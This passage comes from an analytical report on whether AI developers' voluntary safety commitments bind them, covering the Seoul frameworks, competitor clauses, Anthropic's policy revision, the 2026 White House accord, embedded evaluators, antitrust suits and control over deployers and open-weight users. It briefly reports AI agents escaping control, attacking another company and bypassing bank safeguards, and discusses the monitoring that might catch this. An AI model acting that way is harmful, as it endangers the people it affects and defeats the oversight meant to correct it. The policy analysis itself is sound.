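The top score is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The other half averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for all the dangers listed in the commitments, and only they had agreements to share information with the government. The companies seem to have done best where keeping the promise also helped them sell their products,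 much as the chemical companies prevented accidents better than they cut emissions.

These scores measure public disclosure, which the companies had promised only in their commitment on public reporting. A company with excellent security could score zero because it kept the details secret, perhaps for good reason. A company could also earn a point for doing little. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done if they had never signed.

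The low scores are still a problem for anyone deciding whether to believe the companies, because outsiders have little reason to rely on a company's next promise if they can't see that it kept the last one.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. This looks better than the chemical industry association's record on emissions. But large developers that employ people to write about safety will tend to score higher in a study of what companies publish, and the Forum's members are all large developers.

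### What they promised in Seoul

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They included most of the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China joined later, bringing the total to twenty.

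*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) is more demanding than the White House version. Each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below the thresholds.

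But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. Under the text, companies were to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", and nobody was appointed to check. A company's approach could also "evolve", as long as the company published its reasons.

Outsiders can at least easily see who has published a framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. They came from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework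 for AI that runs on its devices.

60% of the signatories had kept the part of the promise that was easiest to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had done so. But companies in France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates hadn't either.

Fewer companies had written down the most important part, the conditions under which they would stop. By METR's count, nine frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six companies are on both lists: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Twenty had promised that, in the extreme case, they would neither develop nor deploy a model.

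Even a published framework may commit a company to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and the wording was often too vague to show what a company would do or whether it had followed through. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed three companies. Two of the three, Mistral and xAI, were Seoul signatories. xAI had a framework on METR's list, but Mistral did not.

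Some companies have acted when their conditions were met. These frameworks consist largely of "if-then" commitments, which require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given capability level. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early warning or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse without proof that its model was dangerous enough to require them. This is evidence of good faith, although Anthropic also says the cost was reasonable.

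California's Senate Bill 53 has since given the frameworks some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. The state can now act as the enforcer that was missing, but each company still writes its own framework. A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to write a vague one, or to change it rather than break it.

### If rivals do not match

Several companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if others are less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also said that the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe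 harm, and that its own safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends some of its measures to the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

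A competitor clause is much easier to defend for dangerous information than for AI systems that might escape their developer's control. If one freely available model will help a novice make a weapon, a second model that refuses protects people much less. But if two companies each run a system that has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster by itself, the total risk is nearly 2%, and either company can roughly halve it by being careful.

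Staying more protective than the rival is also a weak limit. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could lower its own to 45% and still meet this condition. The main limit therefore has to be the requirement not to add meaningfully to the overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

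Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, went further than most later frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a weaker one.

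The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In exchange, it offers a public roadmap of safety goals and will grade itself on them. It will also report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts will review these reports in some circumstances.

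Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem that Askell helped describe in 2019, before joining the company. If one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

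1. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too worrying to dismiss and too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act.
2. Governments had moved slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.
3. One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements at all. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

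Anthropic could have kept the old promise in name by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also said the old version had some success in pushing its own staff to develop better safeguards and in encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within months.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that it had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

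Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, took a gloomier view and headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. Critics can fairly reply to Karnofsky that a pledge to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic gave up its pledge as that situation approached. Anthropic had learned something since making the pledge in 2023, especially about how ambiguous the tests would be, so this is not a pure case of time inconsistency. But its main reason was that rivals might not stop, a risk that everyone knew about when it made the pledge.

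Anthropic's argument for carrying on also depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. That may be true, and the safety grades partly support it. But any developer can believe this about itself, and if all of them do, none will pause.

The new policy is probably a more accurate guide to what Anthropic will do than the old pledge, which was never as credible as it sounded because the company could revise it alone. Still, those who relied on the old pledge are worse off, and they have less reason to rely on its replacement. The change log in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions in the nineteen weeks after the February revision. Some of these changes may have been minor, but a policy hardly constrains a company that can revise it once a month.

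The revision is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's commitment at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. That commitment made no exception for what rivals did. Anthropic can reply that the Seoul text let it change its approach as long as it explained why, and it did explain. If that reply is right, a signatory can withdraw from the strongest of the Seoul commitments by publishing its reasons.

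### Conditional commitments or exits?

OpenAI's clause is better described as an exit than as a conditional commitment like a state's promise in the National Popular Vote compact. It sets out when OpenAI may do less, but commits it to nothing in return if its rivals do more. The clause does put some pressure on rivals, because if one cuts corners to get ahead, OpenAI may follow and remove the advantage. But OpenAI says only that it "may" adjust, so a rival cannot count on this.

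The clause also lets one careless company release OpenAI from its usual requirements. Suppose OpenAI has four serious rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping comparable safeguards. The chance that at least one fails to is about 34%. If the clause required at least two rivals to fall short, the chance would be about 5%. That would make OpenAI's promise much more reliable, but OpenAI would have to keep its usual requirements even if one competitor was reckless.

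Anthropic's new policy comes closer to a conditional commitment. In an appendix, Anthropic commits to following the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This rewards other developers for restraint, and if several companies made matching commitments, each would have a reason to keep its own.

For now, Anthropic decides which developers are relevant and how confident it has to be. The recommendations are mostly for a developer to make "a strong argument" that its systems are safe, and Anthropic admits that companies may disagree about what counts as good enough. It would prefer third parties to judge these arguments. Without such a judge, two companies could make compatible offers and each sincerely believe the other had not met the condition.

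OpenAI's 2018 charter has the same weakness. In it, the company promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and whether its values are good enough, and it is hard to imagine a company in a tight race answering yes to both.

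### Who can bind a developer?

All of these promises depend on someone inside the company being able to enforce them. At OpenAI, the board of a non-profit legally controlled the business and had a duty to put the mission ahead of investors' profits. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Within days of Altman's removal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered them jobs, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

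The dispute shows the limits of formal authority, but it does not show that OpenAI broke a safety promise. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The employees and Microsoft were ratifiers in Putnam's terms, because the board needed their cooperation even though the company's rules gave them no vote. A board that ordered a long and costly pause might face the same revolt. Employees could also use this power to promote safety, by refusing to work on a release they thought was dangerous.

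OpenAI also failed to keep a promise of computing power, though less publicly, if the reports are right. In July 2023, the company announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

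The wording of OpenAI's pledge made it hard to check from the start. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing capacity in 2023 and doubled it every year. If the pledge meant 20 units every year, the team would get a fifth of the company's capacity in the first year but only a fortieth in the fourth. If it meant 20 units spread evenly over four years, the team would get 5 units a year. An outsider could not tell which OpenAI had promised, and the company did not publish the figures needed to check either.

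The promise also required OpenAI to act again each time it divided up its chips. People with products to launch, rather than the team's leaders, controlled that decision. OpenAI could have set aside a fixed block of chips for the team's exclusive use, as the English Parliament set aside taxes for its lenders, but someone would still have needed the power to stop the chief executive from taking the chips back.

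Public officials later gained some of that power. In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Under the settlement, a safety committee of the non-profit can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The committee may withstand a staff revolt no better than the board did in 2023. But OpenAI gave these assurances to officials who can take it to court, so it cannot cancel them simply by publishing a new version of its policy.

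## Can rival AI developers bind one another to a slower pace?

The promises of 2023 and 2024 mostly concerned testing, security and disclosure. In the second half of 2026, the leading developers took up the more demanding idea of improving their models more slowly than they could. By December they had taken many steps in that direction, but only one was a joint promise, and it did not mention pace.

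| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees of several developers sign *Pacing the Frontier* | Statement of agreement |
| Early September | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory safety rules | Proposal for law |
| 12 September | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators | Unilateral act |
| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorse a slower pace | Statement of agreement |
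| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Unilateral act |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Joint promise |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a six-week training delay | Unilateral act |
| 30 November | Anthropic's chief executive outlines a federal law | Proposal for law |
| 30 November | OpenAI calls for shared limits on capability | Proposal for a joint promise |

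### From a letter to two slowdowns

The employees who signed the July statement included senior people at several leading developers. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. Employees cannot commit their companies, so the statement did not bind any developer. But it suggested that a chief executive who slowed down might meet less resistance from staff than OpenAI's board met in 2023.

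On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face. Under his proposal, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

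His plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which he thought would need some help from government. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

Three rivals responded the same day, but only Sam Altman made a promise specific enough to break. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that he agreed and committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators too, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

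OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had not known whether other developers applied comparable standards.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Training would start in January instead of November, mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called this a very substantial delay, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic pushes next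 AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

Anthropic adopted a second limit, aimed at the use of AI to build better AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by at most 50 to 75%. The actual increases would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

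Tech Trenches' critical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. These releases are consistent with the delay, since a training run that starts late affects products months later, but customers would have seen no sign of a slower pace. OpenAI, by contrast, gave up a product as well as training time when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

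### Checking a delay from outside

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start.

The one piece of better evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, when it was about to sell shares to the public. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face expensive lawsuits, so Anthropic could lose money if the statement were false. The statement therefore supports the claim that Anthropic delayed something, but it does not bind Anthropic to delay anything again.

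OpenAI's proposal of 30 November raises the different problem of how to measure capability. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, to be relaxed as safety techniques improve. Before crossing each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, starting with evidence that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman asked other leading developers to make the same commitment (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They did not specify who would enforce the limits.

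To locate the thresholds, OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a passage of N pieces a total probability of P, its perplexity is

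P^(−1/N)

so a model that gives each piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score.

Models divide text into pieces in different ways, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of one in ten billion. If one divides it into 10 pieces and the other into 20, their perplexities are 10 and about 3.2, although they predict the sentence equally well. Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore comply with a threshold while making its model much more capable. OpenAI has published its own scores, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

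### What the six companies signed

The White House accord of 29 September is the only step several companies took together. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it with President Trump, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

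The single page describes four layers of control:

1. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into computer systems.
2. An internal team should make sure that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess it too.
4. An independent committee of the board should receive all their reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

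Connor Martin used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the pact's signers only "believe" that each company "should" put the four layers in place. By his reading, they say they "will" do only one thing, which is meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

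In a passage reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signers call controls and audits critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". This promise has no date, so a company that hired its first auditor in 2030 could argue that it had kept its word.

The accord also has no penalties, and it doesn't define "robust internal controls" or "alignment". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains that the companies can still decide how much oversight they will have. The meetings may matter most, since they give the companies a place to agree on something more definite.

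### The Federal Trade Commission

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks it may also have legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might punish a company that publicly promised these controls and failed to provide them.

This would work best for claims about plain facts. If a company told its customers that an independent auditor had checked its safeguards, but it had never hired one, the commission would have a fairly simple case. If the company had an auditor but poor safeguards, the commission would have to show that they were not "robust". The commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It would normally seek an order telling the company how to behave, which could make the accord binding on that company alone, after it had already broken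 the accord. If the company then disobeyed the order, the commission could ask for fines.

The threat also applies only to companies that made a promise. A new developer that never signed has deceived nobody, as the Cato Institute notes, although a court might eventually treat the accord as the standard of care for the whole industry. Companies that fear the commission have a reason to promise less in future agreements.

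Martin is therefore close to right that nothing in the accord compels the signers to change their behaviour. The commission can make it risky to lie about safeguards, but it cannot use the accord to slow anyone down, because no signer promised to go slower.

On 30 September the commission disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over how they contain their agents and what they disclose about incidents, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to keep out competitors. An official who thinks a promise was self-serving may be eager to catch a company that breaks it, but is unlikely to help the industry make a stricter one.

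### Evaluators inside the building

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to making any promise about pace verifiable. An evaluator working inside a company can look at its training schedule, and would learn little from testing the finished model about whether training started in November or January. In his plan, a team from an organisation such as METR would have access much like an employee's. It would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models.

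An evaluator inside a company could make it much harder for the company to hide a broken commitment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company secretly resumes training during a six-week pause. If rivals relying on rumour have a 5% chance of finding out each week, the company has a 74% chance of going undetected for all six weeks. If an evaluator inside the company has a 50% chance of finding out each week, the company's chance falls below 2%.

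Better detection would also make each company more confident in the others. In the earlier example based on Askell and her co-authors' model, a company should be careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. Five of the accord's signatories compete to train frontier models, so each has four rivals. If restraint is worthwhile only when all four are restrained, the 90% assumed earlier for each of OpenAI's rivals gives a 66% chance that they all will be, just below the two-thirds needed. At 95% each, the chance rises to 81%.

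For this to work, the evaluators' findings have to reach the rivals. An evaluator reassures them much less if the company can block publication or remove the evaluator. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. But those supervisors answer to a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there at the company's invitation.

Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, praised Anthropic and OpenAI for making the commitment but thinks they have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Full access is difficult to give because the details that would let an evaluator judge a training run would often also help a competitor copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes the accord as advocating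 similar steps across the industry, but its terms are weaker, and an outside auditor who visited once a year would probably satisfy them.

Under the voluntary arrangements, each company chooses its own evaluator. The Cato Institute likes this because it avoids the problems of government licensing. But a company can pick a lenient evaluator, and evaluators that need the company's money or goodwill have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic recommended in June that the law require an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. It also proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*.

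Research on pollution supports assigning evaluators. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment would achieve alone. Chimney emissions are also much easier to recheck than a judgment about whether an AI model is safe.

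### Slowing down as a conspiracy

American antitrust law lets any company slow down alone, but it restricts agreements between competitors to do so. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (which now calls itself SpaceXAI) in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow their progress, mainly through Amodei's essay and the three replies, and that subscribers will get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

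The four plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country, which a judge would have to allow, and they would have to prove that an agreement existed. Their argument resembles Gilbert's account of joint commitment, in which people can bind themselves together by openly expressing readiness to commit. The companies' natural defence is that an essay and a few social media posts committed nobody to a slower pace. That is probably correct, but if the companies can easily show that they promised one another nothing, others have less reason to rely on them to slow down.

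A more definite pact would be legally riskier. Developers could copy the methods of longer-lasting cartels by exchanging training schedules and compensating whoever fell behind, but plaintiffs could use the records as evidence against them.

A safety motive may not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered the case of a professional society of engineers whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is itself harmful. The plaintiffs suing the AI companies make the same argument. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them as saying that competitors may not "decide among themselves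 that competition is too dangerous".

Amodei anticipated this and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The argument for a waiver is that without one, lawyers will advise companies not to discuss the things they need to compare, since a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times the damage. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. They may both be right, because the legal risk depends on the activity. Companies can each hire evaluators or publish safety research without much risk, but an agreement that nobody will start training before January is riskier because it limits output.

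The case against a waiver is that companies allowed to discuss their pace could use those talks to make more money. If they all released new models less often, each could keep charging for old ones and spend less on chips, and customers could not tell how much of the delay was for safety. The plaintiffs accept that companies may slow down individually for safety, but object to collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut".

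*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) suggests that the regular meetings under the accord might serve as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. The president's support would make a federal prosecution less likely, but private plaintiffs could still sue, and only a statute would reliably protect the companies from them. It would be safer for the companies to ask for a law that requires them to slow down. American courts generally protect competitors who lobby together, even for rules that would benefit them, and companies that slow down to comply with a law are not conspiring.

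### Who benefits from the rules

That freedom to lobby also raises the suspicion that the leading companies want safety rules because the rules would hurt smaller competitors more. AI Central argues that the signers already operate all four layers of the accord. If Congress later turned it into law, they would have written rules they already obeyed, while smaller companies and open-weight developers would have to build safety departments and hire auditors. A $10 million audit adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 50% to the cost of a $20 million run.

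The usual reply is that rules can exempt anyone who trains models well below the frontier. This is fairly convincing if Congress keeps the threshold up to date, since in a few years an ordinary company may be able to afford to train models that only the largest can train today. Amodei also argues for rules that would restrain Anthropic. He wants states to be free to go further than federal law, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

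The rule may be good even if the companies gain from it. A restaurant chain with spotless kitchens would profit from stricter hygiene inspections, and its customers would benefit too. A better test is whether each rule would reduce the danger if an independent regulator enforced it. By that test, random assignment of evaluators looks better than the accord, which lets companies choose their own evaluators.

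### Can governments do the binding?

A law would remove several of these obstacles. It could cover Microsoft and companies that do not exist yet, and impose penalties that none of the accord's signatories wanted to impose on themselves. Under Amodei's proposal, developers would assess the risks before training a new model, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and regulators could block its release or training.

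Passing such a law is a promise to act in the sense used earlier, so a single veto player can stop it. Trump has called the idea that AI could take over the world a "HOAX", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wants the auditors to report to a federal agency, while David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, would rely on existing law, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). If Congress did pass a law, the same veto players could block its repeal. An understanding with the White House doesn't need their consent, so a president can make or abandon one quickly.

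The executive branch can already hurt AI companies. The Cato Institute mentions export controls, which the government has used against Anthropic's models, and worries that nothing limits how officials might enforce the accord. If punishment can depend on a company's standing with the president rather than on its compliance, the company has little reason to spend money on complying. The government's threat to punish violators must also be credible, as must its promise to leave compliant companies alone.

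American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. If the Americans slowed to 80% of their previous pace and the Chinese did not slow, a lead worth six months of progress would last 30 months. At half the previous pace, it would last 12 months. The lead would shrink more slowly if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, and faster if American companies failed to protect their model weights from theft. So American companies could slow down considerably for a year or two without any Chinese promise and still stay ahead, but they could not do so indefinitely.

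In September the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which helps each side learn of an accident quickly but doesn't limit either side's training. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could go further without trust by agreeing on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. As with any conditional commitment, each would need enough confidence that the other was also restrained, and neither has offered the other anything like an embedded evaluator. Amodei's plan also combines cooperation with export controls meant to hold China back. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the proposed arrangement a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The newspaper has a point, since a government has little reason to accept a slower pace designed to keep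 it behind.

### If the rivals were one company

If the leading American developers had merged, and one chief executive decided when each new model began training, she would not need to wonder whether her rivals were secretly carrying on or which of them counted as relevant. No one could accuse her of colluding with competitors over the pace of training, though the merger itself would have raised antitrust questions. OpenAI's complaint that it paused without knowing what others were doing would no longer apply. These obstacles all come from weak cohesion, and evaluators, a waiver or a law are ways of coping with it.

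She would still need to measure capability before she could limit it, and perplexity would still miss the benefits of step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders would find it just as hard to check her training schedule, perhaps harder, since no rival would have a reason to expose her. Chinese developers would be as close behind, and new companies could still enter. She might also announce a six-month pause in good faith and three months later prefer to start training again. Competition strengthens that temptation, but a company with no competitors would still have investors who wanted the revenue, and would still decide for itself when its models were safe enough.

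## Can developers answer for deployers, open-weight users and AI agents?

Even a single merged developer would depend on other people to keep many of its promises. If it promised that nobody would use its models to break into computers, it would be making that promise on behalf of customers it had never met. The people who could break that promise are downstream actors, meaning anyone who hosts, adapts, deploys or uses a model after its developer supplies it. The term also covers AI agents that act on the model.

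### From the developer to the end user

A question to a model can pass through several companies. For example, a clerk types it into a legal research app, the app's maker sends it to a cloud host, and the host runs a model that a separate developer trained. The table shows how much control the developer usually has over each of the others, although contracts differ.

| Who has access | What the developer can see | What it can forbid | What it can detect | What it can withdraw |
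|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own customers | Questions and answers, unless it has agreed not to keep them | Anything in its usage policy | Misuse that its software or staff recognise | The customer's account |
| A cloud host | Often little more than total use | Uses that its contract with the host rules out | Little without the host's help | The host's right to offer the model |
| A company building on the model | The company's requests, but not what it does with the answers | Uses that its terms rule out | Suspicious patterns in the requests | The company's access |
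| An end user of that company | Part of a conversation, usually without a name | Nothing, except through the company | Misuse that is obvious from the request | Usually nothing, except through the company |
| Someone who has downloaded the weights | Nothing | Uses that the licence rules out | Whatever becomes public | The licence, but not the copy |

Amazon has told customers of its Bedrock service that the developers whose models it hosts cannot see customers' prompts. This protects sensitive data such as hospital records, but a developer that promises to monitor for misuse therefore needs Amazon to do some of the monitoring.

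Withdrawing access can also hurt the wrong people. If one of an app's 50,000 customers is planning a fraud and the AI developer cannot tell which, cutting off the app punishes the other 49,999 too. Threatening to cut off the app may work better than doing it, as it did with medieval towns, because the app's maker can identify the culprit among its customers and remove them. OpenAI lets companies attach an anonymised identifier to each end user's requests, which makes it easier to single out one person.

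Hosted access lets a developer act once it notices a problem. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. Anthropic banned their accounts and warned the victims, but the hackers, who had posed as employees of a security firm, had already got into a few of the organisations.

The company that runs an agent controls some things the developer cannot reach, such as passwords. According to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), American banks have been limiting how long their agents can work, keeping passwords and records away from them, and planning how to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. A developer can recommend these measures, but it usually can't see whether a bank has adopted them.

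### Weights that nobody can recall

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines. The developer can end a user's licence, but the user's copy will still work. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Meta's terms banned military use, and Meta called this use unauthorised, but it could not take the model back.

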